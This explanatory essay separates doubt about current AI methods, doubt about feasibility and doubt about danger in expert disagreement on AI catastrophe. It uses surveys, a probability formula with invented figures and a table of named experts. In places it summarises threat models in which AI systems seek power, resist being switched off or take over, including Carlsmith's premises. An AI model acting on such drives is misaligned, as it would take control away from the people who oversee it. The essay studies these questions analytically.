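# How to separate doubt about current AI methods from doubt about AI risk in expert disagreement

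## Three different beliefs that are all called AI skepticism

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree sharply about whether it could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Public debate tends to call everyone who plays down the danger an AI skeptic, but the term covers three different beliefs. Some skeptics think today's methods will stall before machines match human ability. Others think machines will never match it, whatever the method. A third group accepts that very capable machines will arrive but does not expect them to be dangerous. Anyone who wants to know what an expert's skepticism implies has to find out which of these beliefs the expert holds.

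In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and asked, among other things, for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" This may be right as a forecast about engineering, but it concerns only where one line of research leads. It leaves open whether another line will lead to general AI, and what general AI would do once built. To be a reason not to worry about catastrophe, the reply needs a further claim, for instance that nobody will find another approach for a century. The respondent may believe this and have left it out because survey answers tend to be short.

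Field published ten selected replies to the question. One respondent thought it a misconception that AI will eventually act in a way that destroys humans. Another said that neural techniques can never produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists), but still considered it dangerous to put a neural model in direct control of a vehicle. A third, who was worried about AI risk, complained that people wrongly assume those who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

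### The terms and the three doubts

Current methods are the approach behind today's leading AI systems. Engineers build a large neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units with adjustable connections, and tune the connections on a large amount of data. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. The best-known product is the large language model, or LLM, which developers first train to predict text and then adjust to follow instructions, reason or act. Scaling means using the same methods with a bigger network, more data and more computing power. Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, though writers word the definition differently.

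*Doubt about current methods* is the belief that today's approach will not produce advanced AI, however much anyone scales it up. Someone can hold this belief without thinking that progress is about to stop. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes described himself as having this kind of doubt about LLMs. In a note added in June 2026, he regretted the word "plateau" and pointed out that chess engines get better with every release but still won't take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter. A striking new LLM result therefore counts against the doubt only if it falls in an area where the doubter had predicted failure.

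*Doubt about feasibility* is the belief that no method will produce advanced AI, ever or within any period worth planning for. This view was once common at gatherings of the field. In 2006, a conference marked fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, and its organizers asked attendees when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". Doubt about feasibility entails doubt about current methods, but a person can doubt current methods and still think another method could work.

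*Doubt about danger* is the belief that advanced AI would be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe if somebody built it. This belief is about conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that advanced AI exists. A person can think advanced AI is impossible and still think the conditional risk is high. Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, observes that people who think superintelligence is impossible will typically agree that it could do harm if it existed.

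Yampolskiy's paper catalogues objections to worrying about AI and lists all three doubts separately. He puts "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" among objections about priorities, and the claims that superintelligence is impossible and that it would probably not be catastrophic among the technical objections. But he groups them all under a single label and compares the attitude it describes to the denial of climate science. The comparison doesn't suit such a mixed group, because someone who says that LLMs will stall hasn't denied anything about what a different kind of machine might do.

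The doubts can support one another if a further claim connects them. A linking premise is the claim needed to get from "current methods will stall" to "the risk is low", for example that any successor is many decades away. Conflation is treating one doubt as if it established another without giving a linking premise. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) describes a popular argument that LLMs can never be AGI, AGI needs a new paradigm, and therefore AGI is too far off to worry about. Alexander objects to the final inference. A reader commenting on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the same argument with a linking premise. If LLMs do not reach AGI, the commenter sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and has not yet found the brain's core algorithm. This premise may well be wrong, but it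 can be checked, and if true it implies some years of delay.

### How far the word "paradigm" stretches

People who doubt current methods usually say that AI needs a new paradigm, which can mean almost anything from a small change in method to a fresh start. Alexander traces today's chatbots through a series of discoveries. Neural networks date from the 1950s and multi-layer ones from 1967. He dates modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, to 2010. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, came in 2017. Training on human feedback, which produced the chatbots, followed in 2022, and models that reason at length before they answer came in 2024. He asks anyone who demands a new paradigm how far back in this sequence the new approach would have to diverge.

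Well-known doubters reject different ranges of methods. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may well use deep learning but will not be LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else. The respondent in Field's survey who ruled out all neural techniques would go back to the 1950s. A skeptic could go further still and reject all learning from data in favour of rules that people write by hand. A company that trains a deep network on video and robot experience might be on the way to advanced AI if LeCun is right, but if Field's respondent is right, it is wasting its money, as the makers of chatbots are.

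The boundary can also shift within a single step of Alexander's line. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post separated three claims that all pass for doubt about LLMs. The first is that the present transformer language model will never reach AGI, even if made bigger. The second is that no transformer trained to predict language will, though one trained on other material or toward another objective could. The third is that the transformer is the problem, so a language model of some other design would succeed. The commenter argued that sensible interventions depend on which of these a person means. Developers have also kept changing their methods, and a system that reasons for an hour before answering is already quite different from the text predictor of 2020. Someone who said in 2020 that "language models" would fail may have been right about that year's systems and have no settled opinion on those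 of 2026.

How long a successor might take also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Alexander applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given number of years will probably last about as many again. The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule the next advance of that size is about nine years away. The estimate is sixteen years for an advance as large as deep learning, and fifty-nine for one as large as the multi-layer networks of 1967. The rule is crude, and Alexander expects faster progress because the number of researchers has grown so much. But the estimates range from nine to fifty-nine years entirely because of what "paradigm" is taken to mean. A skeptic's claim that AI needs a new paradigm is therefore much less reassuring if it means an advance on the scale of the transformer than if it means one on the scale of neural networks as a whole.

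There is also no agreement on which boundary is the natural one. Alexander argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, since that seems a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer. Byrnes objects to the inference about deep learning, saying that the brain's networks are not "deep" in the engineer's sense and differ in other ways, and that experts dispute whether any of these differences matter.

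### Surveys that asked the questions apart

Long before chatbots, researchers who polled their colleagues treated the arrival of machine intelligence and its dangers as separate subjects. The earliest clear case is a questionnaire that Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, took to a small conference on the field's social implications at Lake Como in June 1972. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Rosamund Powell (2023) found from archival records that Michie gave each participant two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. One question covered when machines would have "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", on a scale from five to fifty years. Others covered whether human intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced, atrophy or stay as it was, and the risk of an ultimate "take-over".

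Michie then put the questions to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists and reported the results in *Nature*. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* summarizes the predicted dates as split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* gives the median as fifty years away, which makes it 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports that about half of those who replied called the risk of takeover "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most also expected human culture to gain.

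Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers about dates as percentages (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25), but these look like numbers of people, since they add up to 62 and AI Impacts counts 63 respondents. Michie did not report how the answers combined, so we can't tell whether those who expected machine intelligence late also thought takeover negligible. He also did not ask people to assume that intelligent machines would exist when they answered the takeover question. A computer scientist could answer "negligible" because the machines would be harmless or because they would never come, so the takeover answers may still mix the two doubts.

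Other researchers of the time made a similar distinction. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked experts when hypothetical AI products would appear and how desirable their applications would be. Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom filled the gap that Michie had left. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and when it would exist. A further question measured conditional risk by asking the experts to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, the worst being an existential catastrophe.

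The survey's list of approaches also separated doubt about methods from doubt about feasibility. Respondents could choose as many options as they liked. Just under 40% chose artificial neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science, and about a third chose methods that nobody yet knew of. Nearly 18% chose a separate option, "No method will ever contribute to this aim". A researcher in 2012 could evidently take the dangers of machine intelligence seriously without knowing which technology would produce it.

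Michie's contemporaries had been in the same position without knowing it. They mostly worked on symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit facts and rules, and which the field later largely abandoned for neural networks. Powell argues that the harms the Lake Como group had predicted, including cut-throat competition and programs nobody can understand, still occurred, through methods the group had not considered. The episode shows that a risk can remain after the methods change, but these harms are far less severe than extinction, so it lends only modest support to fears of catastrophe.

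### How chatbots tied the debate to one technology

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, one kind of neural network came to stand for AI as a whole. Field notes that the release significantly changed how experts in an earlier survey saw progress toward human-level intelligence. Arguments about danger also began to be about the new systems. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such change. Its writer used to rely on a theory about learned search strategies to explain how an AI might come to pursue its own goals. After ChatGPT, the writer's main explanation was the simpler one that people will try their hardest to turn LLMs into agents because agents are useful.

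When the argument for worrying about AI is based on LLMs, an argument against LLMs looks like a reason not to worry. In April 2023 Byrnes complained that this mistake was "rampant in public discourse". One of his examples is Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin agrees that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She rejects the claim that this will happen soon and by scaling LLMs. By the definitions above, she doubts current methods but not the danger, so a reader who relied on the title would misunderstand her position. Byrnes thought she should have chosen a different title.

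He also blames the worried camp, saying that many people who work on AI risk will grant, if asked, that advanced AI may need new methods, but then discuss every other question as though that were impossible. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in 2025, he guessed that more than 95% of those working on AI safety and governance saw LLMs as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence. One commenter who seemed to fit that description replied that LLMs scaling all the way to superintelligence was not an important part of their own outlook. Another admitted that talk of AGI descended from LLMs had been so dominant that "I just stopped thinking about" any other kind. Cal Newport, a skeptic, also complains in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that many media figures and commentators miss that AI and LLMs are not the same thing.

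### What turns on the difference

Each doubt has its own crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. For doubt about current methods, the crux is what LLMs and similar models can do as they get larger. Byrnes proposes a test in which an AI, with no human help, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. He expects LLMs never to pass it. If they did, he would have to give up his doubt about current methods, but he would still fear advanced AI.

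Byrnes wants advanced AI to come later, but he thinks a pause on giant AI experiments, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, would probably backfire if the real obstacle is a missing idea. Researchers barred from building bigger models would work on finding better algorithms instead. He would rather persuade them to stop publishing the ideas that matter. He also expects the successor to LLMs to need so little computing power that one gaming graphics chip could train it, in which case governments would gain only a little from monitoring giant data centres. Much of his argument depends on that estimate, which he does not defend in the essay. One commenter replied that a new method would first work on a large cluster of machines, more than a year before anyone could make it run on much less computing power. If that is right, monitoring data centres is still worthwhile,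 even for someone who doubts that LLMs will lead to advanced AI.

Whether chatbots succeed or fail has much less bearing on doubt that advanced AI is feasible. The relevant evidence is about brains and computers in general. Byrnes argues that brains already do what advanced AI would have to do, so it must eventually be possible to run something like their algorithms on chips. Someone who rejects this, and thinks no machine will get there in any period worth planning for, has good reason not to prepare for advanced AI and to focus on the harms of existing systems instead. Someone who only thinks LLMs will stall does not have that reason, because preparing may take longer than finding a successor to LLMs.

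Doubt about danger concerns how capable systems would behave and whether people could correct them. Yampolskiy quotes LeCun's argument that evolution gave humans the drive to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. The standard reply is that these drives could arise without being built in, because a machine will achieve almost any goal better if it has resources and nobody switches it off. Someone who finds LeCun persuasive on this point can favour building advanced AI quickly, with ordinary engineering precautions. Experiments on what AI systems do when their instructions conflict with their continued operation could change a fair-minded person's mind on that question, but a forecast that LLMs will stall could not.

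## Writing the disagreement as separate probabilities

Putting numbers on the three doubts shows how much each contributes to a person's overall estimate of the risk. The people who disagree first have to settle on a date, a definition of advanced AI and a definition of catastrophe. Each of them then answers four questions:

- What is the probability *p* that current methods reach advanced AI by the date?
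- If they do not, what is the probability *q* that some other method does so by the same date?
- If current methods produce advanced AI, what is the probability *r1* of an existential catastrophe?
- If another method produces it, what is the probability *r2* of an existential catastrophe?

The total risk is then:

p·r1 + (1 − p)·q·r2

The part before the plus sign covers futures in which current methods produce advanced AI by the date, and the part after it covers futures in which other methods do instead. The two cases can't both happen, so their probabilities add. If both kinds of method might produce advanced AI before the date, p should be the probability that current methods do so first. Leaving out r1 and r2 gives p + (1 − p)·q, the total probability that advanced AI arrives by the date.

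Doubt about current methods means a low p, doubt about feasibility means a low p and a low q, and doubt about the danger means a low r1 and r2. The linking premise "any successor is many decades away" is a claim that q is small. Someone who argues from "LLMs will stall" to "the risk is low" without mentioning q or r2 has left out one of the two terms in the sum.

The conditional risk needs two terms because the method may affect the danger. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. A forum post, *i enjoyed most of iabied*, complains that they switch between a claim about "techniques like those available today" and a claim about any technique. The post's writer sympathises with something like the narrower claim, which concerns r1, but doubts the steps from there to the broader one. In *Is Power-Seeking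 AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) also ties the danger to the method. He expects full alignment to be especially hard in a paradigm like current machine learning, where engineers select systems by their behaviour and do not directly control or understand the systems' objectives.

Both p and q rise as the date moves later. "If they do not" means only that current methods have not succeeded by the date, so (1 − p) includes cases where they succeed later. The conditional risks need a time limit too, because a catastrophe could come years after the AI that causes it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which also writes the risk as a sum over two paths, requires a time horizon before anyone fills in the probabilities. The simplest rule is to apply the date only to the arrival of advanced AI and let r1 and r2 cover whatever follows. Carlsmith instead asks for the probability of a catastrophe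 by 2070, so an AI built in 2069 adds very little to his estimate because it has so little time to cause one.

### An invented example

The three people in this table are invented, and so are their numbers. Their date is 2050.

| | p | q | r1 and r2 | Chance of advanced AI by 2050 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 85% | 17% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% | 11% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 85% | 0.85% |

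A's total is 14% from current methods (0.7 × 0.2) plus 3% from a successor (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 17%. B's total is 2% from current methods plus 9% from a successor, or 11%.

In a debate about chatbots, A and C would be on the same side, since both expect today's approach to succeed, and B would be the skeptic. But A and B both put the chance that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe at 20%. Their totals differ by six points only because their values of p differ. C's total is a twentieth of A's, although the two agree completely about the technology. News that LLMs had stopped improving would bring A close to B but would not settle the argument between A and C.

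Readers could not learn any of this from the totals alone. Someone could match C's 0.85% by sharing A's view of the danger but giving advanced AI only about a 4% chance of arriving by 2050. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise separates two benign outcomes, one without transformative AI and one where it arrives but does not take over. Expecting the first gives a person no reason to feel safe if transformative AI does arrive.

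### When doubt about current methods lowers the total

If A and B agree on q and on a single conditional risk r, their totals differ by r × (0.7 − 0.1) × (1 − q), so the gap closes as q approaches 1. With q at 0.9, A is at 19.4% and B at 18.2%. With q at 0.05, A is at 14.3% and B at 2.9%, so B's doubt about current methods makes B's total about a fifth of A's. When r1 and r2 differ, each point taken off p lowers the total by r1 − q·r2 points. This amount can be negative, meaning that doubt about LLMs raises the total, if a successor is likely to come and would be much more dangerous than an LLM.

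The date has much the same effect, because a successor needs time. Suppose A and B both think that a new approach is very unlikely within ten years and very likely within the century. Keeping both conditional risks at 0.2, and again with invented numbers:

| Date | A's p | B's p | Shared q | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| 2050 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 11% |
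| 2100 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 19.5% | 18.2% |

B can truthfully tell an interviewer who asks about 2035 that the risk is small, and tell another who asks about 2100 that it is nearly one in five. Someone who plans only for the next decade has good reason to care whether B is right about LLMs, but over the century it hardly matters whether B is right.

Real doubters of current methods hold very different values of q. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, groups together everyone who thinks that scaling alone will not reach AGI. Those with the shortest timelines expect targeted innovations to close the gap sometime between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those with the longest think deep learning has fundamental limits and expect AGI in the 2050s or later. For a date of 2050, the first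 group should give a high q and the second a low one.

Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that Scott Alexander applied to new paradigms, gives a rough idea of how far q can move. In its usual mathematical form, something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of a/(a + t) of lasting another *t* years. The transformer is nine years old, so another advance as large would have about a 73% chance of arriving by 2050. Multi-layer networks are fifty-nine years old, so another advance as large as that would have about a 29% chance. If one such advance is enough to produce advanced AI, B's total is 15% in the first case and 7% in the second. The rule is too crude to make either figure reliable.

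### Mismatched dates and definitions

People often multiply or compare probabilities that refer to different dates. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. One of his inputs was a 10% chance that nobody ever builds artificial superintelligence. Max Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, asked him what period this covered, and he replied that he meant any time "till the very distant future". Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that the systems he worries about will not be feasible by 2070. Someone could hold both views without contradiction, so the lower figure doesn't show that the blogger is more confident about AI progress. His 10% also includes the possibility of a global ban, so it mixes a forecast about technology with a forecast about politics.

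Experts can also appear to disagree because they define terms differently. Sarma and colleagues point out that one survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists in a laboratory, when ordinary products use it, and when it affects society as a whole. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

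The definition also affects the conditional risks. A system that beats the best experts at everything is presumably more dangerous than one that matches a typical office worker, and it will probably take longer to build. A stricter definition therefore tends to lower p and q and to raise r1 and r2. This isn't a problem if one person answers all four questions using the same definition. But if p comes from a survey with an easy definition and r1 from a survey with a strict one, the total will be too high.

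### Harm from systems short of advanced AI

The formula assigns no risk to futures in which no method, current or new, produces advanced AI by the date. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion may come before AGI under any definition, and they note that several leading AI companies tie their safety rules to such capabilities. Adding (1 − p)·(1 − q)·r0 to the total includes this risk, where r0 is the risk of existential catastrophe from lesser systems. With r0 at 0.02, A's total rises from 17% to 17.3% and B's from 11% to 11.9%. B's rises more because B thinks it quite likely that only lesser systems will exist in 2050.

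The extra term should count only the same kind of catastrophe as r1 and r2. In a later survey of skepticism, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean discuss the argument that AI must pass through many "if-then" steps to become an existential risk, so a failure at any step would prevent disaster. They call this incorrect because AI is already harmful and because a harmless machine could do terrible damage in the wrong hands. Misuse is a fair example of a route that the skeptic may have left out. But most of the harm AI does today falls far short of extinction, so it is weak evidence about r0. Bentham's Bulldog put misuse at 8%, three times his figure for misalignment, so the total can depend heavily on which risks a person counts.

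### Dependence between the terms

The formula is correct even if the four answers depend on each other, as long as each answer accepts the assumptions in its question, which people find hard to do. To estimate q, B has to suppose that current methods have failed and ask why. If they failed because intelligence is harder to engineer than anyone thought, a successor is probably far away too. If they failed because of some narrow flaw in LLMs, researchers might fix it quickly, with LLMs helping in the search. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of the doubt, in which current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the design that would. B's q should be lower under that version.

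The conditional risks also depend on when AGI arrives. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Someone who agrees with him, and who thinks AGI will require a new method and won't arrive until late in the century, should give a lower r2 because of the timing alone.

Multiplying the average chance that advanced AI arrives by the average chance that it then causes a catastrophe can give the wrong total if the two chances are related. For example, a person might give equal odds to a fast scenario and a slow one. In the fast scenario, advanced AI has a 90% chance of arriving and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. In the slow scenario, both chances are 10%. The averages are 50% and 25%, which multiply to 12.5%, but the correct total is the average of 36% and 1%, or 18.5%. The arrival of advanced AI would itself be evidence for the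 fast scenario, so the conditional risk should be 37% rather than 25%. Survey averages can produce the same error if the respondents who expect AI soonest also fear it most.

### Multiplying many steps

A person who has no direct sense of r1 may try to estimate it in smaller steps. Carlsmith's report is the best-known example. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, hacking or strategy. They also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Such systems only partly overlap with advanced AI, so his figures do not fit the formula exactly. Each of his six premises assumes the earlier ones are true. The last column gives quick estimates that Soares later made for the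 same premises.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
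| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith's first premise covers advanced AI built by any method, so his 65% corresponds to p + (1 − p)·q. His other five premises multiply to about 8%, which corresponds to the conditional risk. Soares's conditional figure is about 81%, so the two disagree far more about how dangerous advanced AI would be than about its arrival.

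Carlsmith warned against taking his 5% too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He called the estimate a lower bound because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

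Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected to Carlsmith's method as well as his numbers. He argued that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, and if they assign about one half to each of *n* steps, the answer will be about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the number of steps.

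Yudkowsky raised the objection in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%. Trump passed the first four. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes: people revise their picture of the world too little when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome, and favour middling probabilities.

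Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work, and Yudkowsky had called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones and saw only one plausible route to revival. He conceded that it is very hard to properly imagine that several surprising things have already happened, but pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who complete each step, and that this works better than guessing the final figure. On Kaufman's Facebook page, a former participant in a large forecasting project recalled that its top forecasters broke questions down this way all the time. Neither side offered more than a few cases, so the exchange does not show how often the method misleads.

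Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments have many independent parts whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the skill was in splitting an argument where it naturally divides, and that three premises was close to the minimum for this one. He had tried three in his appendix, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If the number of steps had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one, but the match is only weak evidence in his favour because he had deliberately made the two versions consistent. He granted that trillion-dollar damage and total loss of control might be more correlated than he had assumed, and said he had been thinking of revising that premise.

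A shorter list would not have satisfied Soares anyway. He suggested writing survival as a list of requirements too, such as twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive without meeting all three, just as Yudkowsky complains that optimists neglect alternatives. In the dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a character called Simplicia makes the same objection to a pessimist who argues that humans would have to solve a long series of problems correctly on the first critical try. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* observes that adding up routes can also mislead, because anyone who lists many ways for a disaster to happen and slightly overestimates each will get a very large total.

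Bentham's Bulldog knew about the objection when he reached his 2.6%. He multiplied the probabilities of five stages, said each was conditional on the ones before, and argued that a theory with several controversial steps deserves some skepticism for that reason. Even at 90% a step, he noted, five steps give only 59%. The arithmetic is right, but Harms replied that calling a number conditional does not ensure that it is. Bentham's Bulldog had also appealed to general uncertainty about each step, and Harms showed that such an appeal can also produce a high estimate of risk. Someone who gave humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years would be predicting a 63% chance of extinction.

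The four-question formula multiplies at most three numbers, so this bias can have little effect unless someone calculates r1 or r2 from a longer chain of probabilities. Anyone who does so can check the result by also estimating directly how likely a catastrophe would be if such systems existed. If their direct estimate is 20% but their chain gives 8%, they need to resolve the inconsistency before anyone can say how much they doubt the danger. C's 1% might come from a settled view that machines will have no drive to take power, or from multiplying seven steps at 50% each, which gives 0.8%. In the second case, C may have no firm opinion about the danger.

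## Placing named experts by what they say on each question

Public figures hardly ever give the four probabilities that the formula needs. They give speeches and mostly answer whatever interviewers ask, so anyone placing an expert has to work from those remarks. A workable rule is to look for the person's own dated statement on each of three questions: whether current methods will produce advanced AI, whether any method will, and whether advanced AI would be dangerous if built. If the person hasn't answered a question, its cell stays blank.

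If an expert has not addressed a question, the answer is better left blank. Guesses about what an expert thinks of LLMs based on how worried the expert is, or on the expert's employer, can be wrong, and so can headlines and opponents' summaries. The date of a statement matters because the systems keep changing. It also helps to note which system and which outcome the expert meant, since "AI" can refer to ChatGPT in one sentence of an interview and to a hypothetical superintelligence in the next.

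The table below applies the rule, mostly to statements from 2025 and 2026. A blank means the person didn't answer the question in the statements used for that row, but may well have answered it elsewhere. "Reported" marks an entry based on another person's account.

| | Will current methods produce advanced AI? | Will any method? | Would advanced AI be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Not by scaling LLMs (2025, April 2026) | | Not worried "at all" about extinction (October 2026) |
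| Gary Marcus | LLMs are only a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (December 2025) | Superintelligence "presumably", eventually (September 2026) | Extinction "maybe 3%" (July 2025); lesser catastrophes likely |
| Steven Byrnes (essays of 2023 and 2025) | Not LLMs | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | | | Extinction 10–20%, or above 50% (both reported) |
| Yoshua Bengio | | | Deeply concerned (reported, October 2026) |
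| Evan Hubinger | | | Extinction above 10% within a decade (September 2026) |
| Paul Christiano | | | Permanent loss of control unless alignment improves (September 2026) |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | | Reject the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence (April 2025) | Reject utopian and dystopian visions alike (April 2025) |
| AI Now Institute | Doubtful (about 2025) | | |
| Michael I. Jordan | | Superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" (October 2026) | |
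| Eryk Salvaggio | Evidence is "flimsy" (October 2025) | | |

### Three doubters of LLMs

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying on a podcast that scaling LLMs will not be enough to reach human-level AI. Brown University (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach that level "complete BS". He wants machines that learn from video, sound and scientific data to predict what the world will be like after they act.

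LeCun's view of the danger is harder to pin down. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Taken alone, this is about total risk, and someone who thought advanced AI was centuries away could say the same. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report, he gave his reasons at an event in Seoul that October. He said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take over.

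Only the second of these reasons concerns advanced AI, and many people who worry about AI risk accept the first. Axios' explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, also concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. LeCun belongs among those who doubt the danger because of what he said about gradual progress. He has raised more than a billion dollars to build a successor to LLMs, so he presumably expects it to work, but the middle cell of his row is blank because none of these remarks is a forecast.

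Gary Marcus is harder to place. At a December 2025 event described in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said that LLMs are not AGI but let people think about what a world with AGI would be like. He also said that nobody can really align LLMs (make them reliably do what their makers intend) and that the world needs a much stronger solution. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus adds that machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually. So he doubts current methods but expects some other method to succeed.

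Marcus's headlines about the danger seem to contradict each other. In July 2025, *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* raised his estimate of the chance that AI will drive humans extinct from almost nothing to "maybe 3%". (P(doom) is slang for a person's total probability of an AI catastrophe.) Fourteen months later, he told a television host not to worry about extinction by 2030. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible could write both articles. A person who had read only the headlines would probably have thought that he joined the worried side in 2025 and left it in 2026.

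His 3% is also not an estimate for the question in the last column. He reached it by imagining a powerful and reckless person, with Elon Musk as his example, putting a poorly controlled AI in charge of robots and weapons all over the world. The AI in this scenario is "not necessarily very smart", so most of the 3% belongs to r0, the risk from systems short of advanced AI, and is little help in estimating r1 or r2. Marcus came closer to an answer in 2026, when he argued that nobody has explained well how machines would kill every last human, even if they were superintelligent and wanted to take over. He doubts extinction in particular, and his argument does not rule out a collapse from which humanity never recovered. In 2025 he thought some lesser catastrophe was likely, mainly because of what bad actors might do with AI.

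Byrnes has a complete row because his essays address each question. He isn't very sure that LLMs will fall short, and he doesn't want to discourage anyone from preparing for the chance that they become dangerous. Someone who knows only that an expert doubts LLMs can't tell whether that expert shares LeCun's unconcern, Marcus's mixed views or Byrnes's alarm.

### What a worried expert's number implies

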